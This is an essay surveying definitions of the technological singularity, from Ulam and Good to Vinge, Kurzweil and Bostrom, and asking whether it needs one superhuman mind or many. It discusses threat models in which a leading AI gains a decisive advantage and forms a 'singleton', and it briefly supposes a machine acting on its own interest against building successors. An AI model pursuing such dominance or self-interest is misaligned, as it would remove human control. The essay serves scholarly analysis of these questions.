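# Does the technological singularity require a single superhuman mind or a distributed process of change?

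## What "the singularity" has been used to mean

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history caused by technology. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value. The usual example is the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. Astrophysicists later used the word for the centre of a black hole. Since the 1950s, people who write about the future have used it for a point in human history after which the familiar patterns of life no longer hold.

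Writers have never agreed on what would bring about the singularity. Some mean the arrival of one artificial mind far more capable than any human. Others mean a growing system of people and machines that can do together what no member could do alone, or an acceleration of technology that nobody directs. Still others care mainly about the result, that people can no longer predict or control events. According to *The technological singularity definition* (2016), the accounts conflict so badly that some people doubt whether the term means anything. A person waiting for one superhuman machine would look for different evidence than a person waiting for a general acceleration, and the two could disagree about whether the singularity had happened even if they agreed on every fact.

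### From an obituary to a bestseller

The historical use of the word goes back to one sentence in an obituary. Stanislaw Ulam wrote *John von Neumann* (1958) in memory of his friend and fellow mathematician, who had done early work on electronic computing. Ulam recalls a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on in the form we know.

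Ulam says nothing more about the idea, and gives no date and no cause apart from the acceleration itself. His sentence doesn't mention a machine mind, although von Neumann was interested in machines. A few pages later, Ulam describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and his late curiosity about the nervous system. One recollected sentence, published after von Neumann's death, is weak evidence of what he believed. But his own 1955 essay, which Fortune republished in 2013 as *Can we survive technology*, has a similar subject. In it he argued that civilisation as a whole was in trouble because the accelerating industrial revolution had run out of geographical and political room, in a world too small and too poorly organised for its technology.

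In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any man, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected it to design still better machines, and he called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote of a single first machine, but Alan Turing had written of several in 1951, in a passage that the futurist David Wood quotes in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*. Turing expected thinking machines to "converse with each other to sharpen their wits" and, at some stage, to take control.

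Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. He had used the word in *Omni* magazine in 1983, and he argued for the idea at length in a paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge predicted that humans would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Ulam's sentence, but thought von Neumann still had "normal progress" in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

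The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and its effects so deep that human life is irreversibly transformed. Kurzweil bases this prediction on a claimed law of accelerating returns, and he expects people to merge with their technology. He quotes the von Neumann sentence but omits the words about changes in the mode of human life, and he takes "accelerating" to mean exponential, which Ulam had not written. He also specifies that the growth rates he predicts are enormous but always finite, which the word "singularity" obscures.

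### Vinge's four routes

Readers often treat Vinge's paper as the founding statement of the idea that a superhuman machine will one day wake up. That is one of four ways in which he thought superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Links between humans and computers become so close that the users may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
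- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the waking computer is plainly a single machine, and even here Vinge wrote "computers". The waking network would be one entity, but its parts would include many people with minds of their own. Close interfaces and biological enhancement would produce superhuman individuals, presumably many of them, since engineers and doctors can offer the same improvement to more than one person. Nothing in either route makes those individuals into one agent, meaning something that has goals and acts on them as a unit.

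Vinge called the routes through people intelligence amplification, and thought they were very likely easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. One project he recommended was software for office teams whose designers would regard the group as a "combination organism". Another was the worldwide Internet as a joint tool of humans and machines, which he said was progressing fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". His evidence was modest. He believed that the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity if administrators had not been able to ask for help on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. He also guessed that a strongly superhuman intelligence would itself be a "Society of Mind", Marvin Minsky's phrase for a mind composed of many smaller agents. In the closing pages, he described the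 ability to copy and merge pieces of a self as an essential feature of such minds.

Parts of the same paper support the opposite view. Vinge imagined the moment itself surprising researchers who had only been "tweaking some parameters" in a model, which sounds like one machine in one laboratory. He also conceded that people who talk about superhuman beings usually picture an AI project. But he ruled out a singularity produced by acceleration alone. If superhuman intelligence never emerged, he expected engineers to fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and performance curves to level off in the early 2000s. People might remember the result as a golden age, but progress would end there. Vinge's singularity therefore needs superhuman intelligence somewhere, and the paper leaves open whether that means one mind or many.

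Vinge later leaned towards many minds rather than one. In notes for a conference talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he kept AI, intelligence amplification and networks on the list, dropped biology as a separate entry and added "Digital Gaia", his name for networked sensors and processors spread through every object and through our bodies. In 1993 he had compared the singularity to the rise of humans, a single species that outstripped the rest. By 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion, the geologically sudden appearance of many complex forms of life about half a billion years ago, might be a closer comparison. But he still considered it a major question whether the "first-movers" among the new minds would block the others.

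### Three schools that clash

By 2007 "the singularity" had enough different meanings to annoy Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk. On the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which supports his work, he sorted the discussion into three schools and identified a core claim and a strong claim for each.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. On this view, people underestimate future change because they expect roughly as much as they have seen in their own past. The school's strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.

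Yudkowsky attributed the "event horizon" view of the singularity to Vinge, and named it after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see. In this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the present. In its strong form, the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move.

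Yudkowsky traced the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good and supported it himself. In his account, the core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong claim, he compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, ability surges far above the human level before it meets physical limits.

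Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another and that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions for 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon, because nobody can outguess such a mind, and the strong intelligence explosion, because progress would no longer follow the old curve once the researchers thought at the speed of transistors. The strong event horizon and the strong intelligence explosion are also in tension, although Yudkowsky did not spell this out. Anyone who says that ability will shoot up to the physical limits is making a prediction about a future that is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable.

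Yudkowsky also held that the event horizon was the original meaning, because he credited Vinge with coining the term. That fits the 1983 *Omni* piece, where Vinge compared the coming transition to the impenetrable centre of a black hole. It fits less well with the 1993 paper, where superhuman intelligence is the essence and the blocked view follows from it, and it leaves out Ulam's earlier use of the word. None of the three schools requires a single mind. Yudkowsky's example of the closed loop was humans with brain-computer interfaces who design the next generation of those interfaces.

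### Four readings and two questions

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later collected a longer list of nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) and repeated it almost unchanged in *Models of a Singularity* (2011). He observed that many writers, including Vinge, mix several of these meanings, and that the word "singularity" has led critics to assume that something must become infinite and to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical.

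Most of the nine meanings fall under four readings. On the single-mind reading, the singularity is the arrival of one artificial mind far more capable than any human. On the society reading, it is the rise of a system of many interacting minds, human and artificial, whose joint ability far exceeds that of any member. On the process reading, it is a period of technological acceleration driven by a feedback loop, in which products of technology speed up the making of more technology. No agent needs to direct this process. On the effect reading, the singularity is the point at which humans can no longer predict or control what happens, whatever the cause.

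Three further terms are easy to confuse with these readings. Superintelligence is a system that far outperforms humans in nearly all intellectual work, though it need not be one mind. Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which then builds still better AI, with little or no human help. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in machine ability that recursive self-improvement would cause. Recursive self-improvement could occur in a single program that rewrites itself or across a thousand separate systems that work on one another's successors.

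| Sandberg's meaning | In brief | Nearest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy with it | Process |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of technology | Process |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Single-mind or society |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human intelligence comes into existence | Single-mind or society |
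| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee the future from present knowledge | Effect |
| Phase transition | Life shifts to a new form of organisation | Society, in most versions |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection ends in a crisis | Process |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops accelerating and starts to slow | Process, at its peak |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | Process, taken literally |

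The four readings raise two questions, and writers often answer one as though that settled the other. The first is who or what acts. The single-mind reading has one agent, the society reading has many, the process reading doesn't require any agent to be in charge, and the effect reading leaves this open. The second is whether the singularity happens on a particular date or over a period of time.

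Kurzweil answers the second question inconsistently. He defines the singularity as a period, but later in the same chapter he calls it an "imminent event". In a set of questions and answers about the book, he sets its date at 2045, when he estimates that the nonbiological intelligence created in that one year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He also says there that technical progress too fast for unenhanced humans to follow will mark the singularity. His account combines three readings. The test of whether humans can follow the progress comes from the effect reading, the merger of humans and machines to which he applies it belongs to the society reading, and the growth law behind that merger belongs to the process reading.

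The answers to the two questions can combine in any way. One machine might acquire its abilities over decades, and a network of people and machines might cross a threshold overnight, as in Vinge's second route. Ulam's sentence refers to a point in history but not to an agent. Wood's own definition includes more than one superhuman AI and allows the change to take up to about a decade. Sandberg uses a very simple model to show that a definite date does not require acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant at X, while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, Y = a + bt, where a is its starting level, b its yearly gain and t the time in years. Machines then overtake humans at exactly t = (X − a)/b. People may still experience the crossing as a sudden jump, because they notice differences between minds near their own level far more readily than differences among much weaker ones.

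## One superhuman mind: the argument and its premises

The single-mind reading grew out of the argument for an intelligence explosion by Good, which has five steps:

1. There will be an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human being can.
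4. Each of those machines could design a better one in turn.
5. So machine intelligence will explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good gives no reason in this passage to expect such a machine. By definition, it could design better machines than any human being could, but it does not follow that each new machine could design a better one. The philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good only implies that the process can repeat. A machine might improve on human designs once and then get stuck, in which case there would be no explosion. Good also compares his machine with individual people, although people build advanced machines in large groups.

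### From human level to far beyond it

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restates the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades.

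Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war and a shortage of energy or money. People might also decide against building a successor, or stop others from building one, and a machine might conclude that a smarter successor is not in its interest. Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely obstacle. He defined defeaters narrowly because the conclusion would be trivially true if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as one. Under this definition, a machine that tries to design a better one but can't is a counterexample to the argument.

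Chalmers gives two arguments for the claim that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible because people cannot easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more faithful emulation only matches the original brain more closely. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to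 be extendible, and he adds that if emulation came first, emulated researchers on fast hardware could help to find an extendible method.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) objects that a system can get better at a task without getting better at improving itself. For example, deep learning had made computers good at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning. The distinction is sound, but the example is out of date. Ord lists AI systems that have found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. The objection also doesn't affect Chalmers's step from AI to AI+, which only requires that humans be able to extend the method. Machines have to take over the work on the way from AI+ to AI++.

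He argues for that last step by induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every system can create a successor that is at least δ more intelligent than itself, superintelligence arrives after a finite number of generations. With δ as a steady 10% gain, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow. The cases differ in whether they satisfy the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

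### Does intelligence form one scale?

A 10% gain in intelligence makes sense only if intelligence can be measured numerically. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He also takes seriously the view that intelligence is many separate abilities rather than a single property.

He avoids the problem by making the argument without the concept of intelligence. He assumes that for some capacity G, such as programming ability, more G always brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems with G. He also assumes that we can create a system with more G than we have. G will then explode, absent defeaters. If another capacity H, such as a kind of scientific reasoning, rises whenever G rises far enough, H will explode too.

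This version is easier to defend than Good's but supports a weaker conclusion. Good's machine surpasses people in all intellectual activities, whereas here only G and the capacities that accompany it are sure to grow. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that the capacity for science will grow with G than that the capacity for happiness will. He also allows that a capacity might appear in "a line of offshoots", separate systems built by the main series of designers. An explosion of this kind could produce a family of specialised systems, none of which is the best at everything.

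Economists and others who have recently modelled AI that improves AI have mostly avoided the measurement problem in another way. Ord points out that the growing quantity in their models is often the efficiency with which AI uses computing power. As efficiency rises, the same computers can do the work of more researchers. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains an open task. He regards the labour models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on its own intelligence. But these models describe a growing workforce of roughly human quality, which is far short of a mind much more intelligent than ours.

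### Does each gain pay for the next?

Chalmers knew that the argument depended mostly on the proportionality thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on the original paper, he repeats a parody he heard from a teacher in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion, yet the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish that an intelligence explosion would happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns anyway. A designer of AI might escape those limits, but showing this would require evidence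 about AI design.

The evidence he offered in 2010 was thin. He wrote that the difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average human seemed relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

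Thorstad's own case rests on the general experience that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, because the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problem rather than from whoever works on it. He argues that the claim of such extraordinary growth requires extraordinary evidence, which its defenders have not supplied, though he doesn't claim to have shown that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

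The best reply is that the number of researchers can grow too. Among humans it grows slowly, but every gain in AI efficiency adds AI researchers at no extra cost in hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the contest between the two as an equation:

rate of progress = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, R is research output and k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the amount of AI labour grows as A^η and nothing else limits research, progress speeds up whenever λη is greater than β, even if ideas are getting harder to find. Thorstad's examples show that β is above zero, which the model already assumes. The question is whether λη is greater than β. Tadepalli's central estimate of the ratio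 λη/β is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52.

But bottlenecks may also hold research back. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm with ten equal parts. Even if nine of them speed up without limit, the whole runs only ten times faster. Tadepalli's model has a similar ceiling. If AI can do a share α of the tasks in AI research, and human researchers move to the rest, research output can rise by at most a factor of (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), however much AI labour there is. Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. When σ is zero and α is nine-tenths, the ceiling is Thorstad's factor of ten. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, it is about 370. The ceiling also rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks, so a bottleneck stops the process only if AI can't overcome it. Computing power for experiments, which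 Tadepalli's model leaves out, could be another bottleneck. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), whether it would make the process fizzle out depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Thorstad also argues that ability grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains, and he invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. One candidate now comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. It tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human.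 Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months. The tasks are in software and research, and nobody has shown that a model that can complete tasks twice as long is twice as intelligent or twice as good at designing AI.

Some of the disagreement is about how much growth the singularity requires. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. Chalmers thinks that even if algorithms stopped improving, greater speed and numbers alone might produce a system very close to AI++.

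### Intelligence and its surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion comes from a misunderstanding of intelligence. Crivello quotes his main points in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet claims that general intelligence does not exist, because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also claims that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in our civilisation, and that our environment currently limits us more than our brains do. If he is right, a better brain in the same surroundings would gain little.

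Francois Chollet mocks the idea of intelligence as a superpower that lets its holders reshape the world. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) observes that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. The comparison has some force. Chimpanzees raised in human homes are surrounded by human culture but can make little use of it, so the brain must set limits as well. But the comparison doesn't show that a brain better than ours would gain as large an advantage over us from the same culture as we have over chimpanzees.

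Chalmers had already given a more direct answer to a version of this objection from his commentators. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, he wrote, designers can give AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate the whole environment. This reply preserves the intelligence explosion but weakens the single-mind reading. A community of systems with a shared culture would then improve from one generation to the next, and no member need be far more capable than a human. Chollet's argument is therefore mainly an objection to the idea of a lone mind that outgrows everything around it by thinking.

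### Smarter than any person, or better than the profession

No researcher today could build a leading AI system alone from scratch. Thousands of people design the models, the software and the chips, and they rely on what earlier researchers wrote down. Yet Good and Chalmers both require only that a machine surpass the best single human. A machine could do that and still design far worse machines than the thousands of people who built it.

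The argument has a gap in the step from one generation to the next. Chalmers reasons that a machine more intelligent than humans can design a better machine than humans can. Since humans designed the first such machine, it can design one better than itself. This works only if the machine surpasses its designers as a group. In the formal version, Chalmers writes "Let AI₀ be us", and so treats all of us as the first designer in the series.

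Suppose the best human programmer scores 100, and a large team builds a machine that scores 120. By the proportionality thesis, the machine is at least 20% better at building machines than the best programmer. But the best programmer, working alone, might manage to build only a machine that scores 10. The thesis then guarantees only a successor that scores 12, which is far worse than the machine that built it. For each machine to be better than the last, the first one has to be better at designing machines than the whole team. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) do compare machines with groups when they write of systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole", but they are describing the end of the process, and the difficulty is at the beginning.

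How much a machine adds depends on its quality and the number of copies. Suppose 5,000 specialists build the best machine in the world, and it does the work of ten of them.

| What joins the 5,000 specialists | Total effort, in specialists | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One machine worth ten specialists | 5,010 | 0.2% more |
| 500 copies of that machine | 10,000 | Twice as much |
| 5,000 copies of that machine | 55,000 | Eleven times as much |
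| One machine worth 5,000 specialists | 10,000 | Twice as much |

A single machine that could do the work of ten experts would barely change the pace of research. To matter, it would have to be hundreds or thousands of times better than an expert, or exist in hundreds or thousands of copies. Making copies looks much easier, because software is easy to copy if there are enough computers to run it.

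The table assumes that effort adds up, which favors the copies. If researchers duplicate enough of one another's work that λ in Tadepalli's equation is 0.5, eleven times the effort makes progress only about 3.3 times faster. Some work may not add up at all. Tadepalli contrasts first-year computer science students with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and finds it implausible that any number of the students would do better research than Radford. Tadepalli's model therefore requires AI to improve in two ways. It has to become able to do a growing share of the research tasks, because no number of copies can do a task that is beyond all of them. It also has to do more work per unit of computing power, because otherwise a fixed stock of computers is spread ever more thinly over those tasks.

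*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the stronger claim that new insights come one after another, so extra copies do nothing to produce them. Faster thinking would still help, since a system that thinks a hundred times faster than a human could do a year of such work in under four days. If this is right, one very fast mind is more useful than many slower ones, at least for the discoveries that matter most. But the claim is the prediction of a model, and it assumes that a second researcher with a different hunch never shortens the search.

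In a discussion below the summary of *rebooting the singularity*, the co-author imagines a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher. Her copies would arrive without new ideas or training, but they could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring from a limited pool has to accept weaker people. A critic answers that science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement, so a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with her blind spots. Both accept that the first few copies would each add about as much as Ava does. They disagree about large numbers of copies, and the example of the 5,000 specialists depends on a large number.

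Speed blurs the contrast between quality and quantity. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. It would look from outside like a single mind of extraordinary quality, but it might consist of hundreds of ordinary geniuses sped up more than a hundred million times.

### Where the single mind comes in

If all of Chalmers's premises were true, it would follow that, absent defeaters, there will be systems far beyond human level in at least some important abilities, but not that anything becomes infinite. Ord proves that even a runaway series of improvements can't reach infinity by a definite date unless the time each round takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. As long as designing, building and testing a new system takes some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but remains finite.

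The argument also does not settle how many superhuman systems there will be. Good's phrase "the first ultraintelligent machine" refers to the earliest one and allows for others, and his reasoning requires successors. Chalmers explains in a footnote that he uses "AI" partly as a mass noun, as in "AI exists", so "there will be AI++" is true whether there is one system or a million. He also considers how several AI+ systems might affect one another. One that badly wanted to create smarter successors could perhaps make an explosion inevitable if it came first, but the others might keep it under control if it came later.

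The argument therefore neither assumes nor concludes that there is only one mind, although that picture usually accompanies it. To reach that conclusion, one has to add premises about rivalry, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in an argument that Thorstad summarises. Bostrom expects superintelligence to emerge within minutes, days or months, too quickly for competitors to catch up. The leading project would then gain a decisive advantage, and its AI could form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Ord agrees that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. But Thorstad notes that slower progress gives others time to compete and react, and the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether one project could pull so far ahead.

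Even a singleton need not be one mind, because a council or a million cooperating programs can also act as a single agency. Similarly, the 5,000 copies could outdo the profession that built them, but they would fit the single-mind reading only if many copies of one program can count as one mind.

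## When many machines count as one mind

Five thousand copies of one program could be one superhuman mind or a large research staff, depending on how one counts minds. The question rarely comes up with people, because each person has one body and one memory. Software has no such boundary, because a company can run the same program on thousands of computers, copy it halfway through a task, or let several copies write to one file.

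### Speed, quality and collectives

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, much as many human tasks are beyond other animals. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any current thinking system. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom thinks a collective is especially good at problems that split into parts, and can be improved by adding members or organising them better. He also expects that each form could eventually lead to the others.

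The collective form starts with many intellects, but its definition doesn't limit how closely they work together. If the members shared every thought as it arose, the collective would be hard to distinguish from one large intellect. Speed could also prevent outsiders from telling, just by watching, whether a system contains one mind or many. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software agents whose computers keep getting faster. If everything inside sped up by the same factor, the agents might notice nothing, but people outside would soon be unable to follow what was going on. Hutter suspects that the society would come to look to them like a physical process.

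### One authority, many minds

Bostrom's term "singleton" describes a form of government, which need not be a single mind. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, requires the agency at the top to be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Possible examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

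A singleton may contain "an enormous variety of independent agents" with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom uses the word "agency" most broadly when he considers convergence. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same values, those cultures and their values would together form a singleton, even though no office or machine would issue orders.

A single mind need not be a singleton, since a superhuman machine might be confined to a laboratory or face several governments strong enough to resist it. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he cites the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. But that trend has brought more and more minds under one organisation, so it doesn't support the idea that a single mind will end up in charge.

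### Four tests of unity

Four tests help to decide how far a set of parts forms a unit:

- **Shared goals:** the parts want the same outcome, and none of them minds which part brings it about.
- **Shared memory:** what one part learns is available to the others, which rely on it as they rely on what they learned themselves.
- **A single point of decision:** one procedure settles what the whole will do, and the parts act on the result.
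- **Dense communication:** the parts influence one another's thinking while it is still going on, at a rate comparable to the flow of information inside each part.

Two agents can describe their goals in the same words and still be rivals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, observe that a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. They also imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, the law can't deter Betty by punishing Anna, so it has to treat them as two agents. But if each is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can continue. Only a penalty for both will then have any effect, so the law should treat them as one agent. They would still have two brains and two trains of thought,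 so shared goals alone do not make one mind.

The test of memory raises the question of where a mind stops. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the head. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. He always carries the notebook and trusts its contents without checking. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of his mind, because it does for him what memory does for others. Critics reply that using a tool does not make it part of the user.

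If Clark and Chalmers are right, a database that thousands of AI agents consult in this way could be part of each of them. Schneider (2024) discusses the extended mind alongside collective intelligence and AI, and opens with a quotation about an "all-human cerebrum" that need not be in any one place. But minds can overlap yet remain separate. Two people who relied on the same notebook would share many memories but might still want different things.

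The most useful theory for decisions is the account of group agency by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) builds on this account and gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has beliefs about how things are, has desires about how they should be, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those desires in light of its beliefs. List thinks firms, courts and states can meet all three. He argues that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that we have provisional reason to accept whatever our best explanations require.

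A random collection of pedestrians is not a group agent, because treating it as an agent explains nothing. Workers on strike are not a group agent either, because they cooperate but still decide individually. Members of a group agent may disagree deeply about what it should do, provided that observers still need to treat it as an agent to explain its behaviour. Group agency therefore depends partly on the observer. Someone who could follow every employee's reasoning might explain a firm's behaviour without mentioning the firm's goals.

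Communication counts as dense or sparse relative to the speed of thought, so distance matters only if it causes delay. To attack the prejudice that a mind must be in one piece, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, imagines "supersquids", intelligent sea animals whose brains lie mostly in a thousand detachable limbs. The limbs exchange light signals so quickly that the animal still thinks as one mind while they roam the sea. Human organisations are much less tightly connected. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can step in at once, but the company contributes only the procedures it worked out months or years before.

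### Acting as a unit and being conscious

A system could pass all four tests and have no experiences. Schwitzgebel's supersquids are part of an argument aimed at materialists, who believe that people are conscious because their matter has the right organisation. He thinks materialists should accept that supersquids are conscious, since supersquids talk, write and philosophise as we do. He thinks materialists should also accept that "antheads" are conscious. These are mammoth-like aliens with ten million insects in place of neurons, and they love Shakespeare although no single insect knows anything about him. If so, a mind can have scattered parts, and those parts can be animals. Most materialists also believe that rabbits are conscious, so they cannot hold that consciousness requires great intelligence. Schwitzgebel concludes that if materialism is true, the United States, with its people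 as parts, is probably conscious too.

One way to deny that a group of conscious beings is itself conscious is to adopt a rule that no conscious being can consist of others. The philosopher Hilary Putnam adopted such a rule for pain, but his only argument was that it would be absurd for a swarm of bees to feel pain as one. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi holds that consciousness exists only at the level of organisation that integrates the most information. Schwitzgebel replies that a large and complicated enough election could then integrate more information than any voter's brain. On Tononi's view, the last postal ballot would make every voter unconscious without changing how any of them behaved.

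Kammerer, in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), defends another principle for excluding group consciousness. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle looks ad hoc and may not exclude all existing groups. List (2016), in *What is it Like to be a Group Agent?*, uses Tononi's theory to argue tentatively that group agents have no consciousness. He therefore treats a state as an agent but not as conscious, and none of his three conditions for agency requires experience. The single-mind and society readings also concern what systems can do, so neither depends on whether those systems are conscious.

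### Which part of an AI system is the mind?

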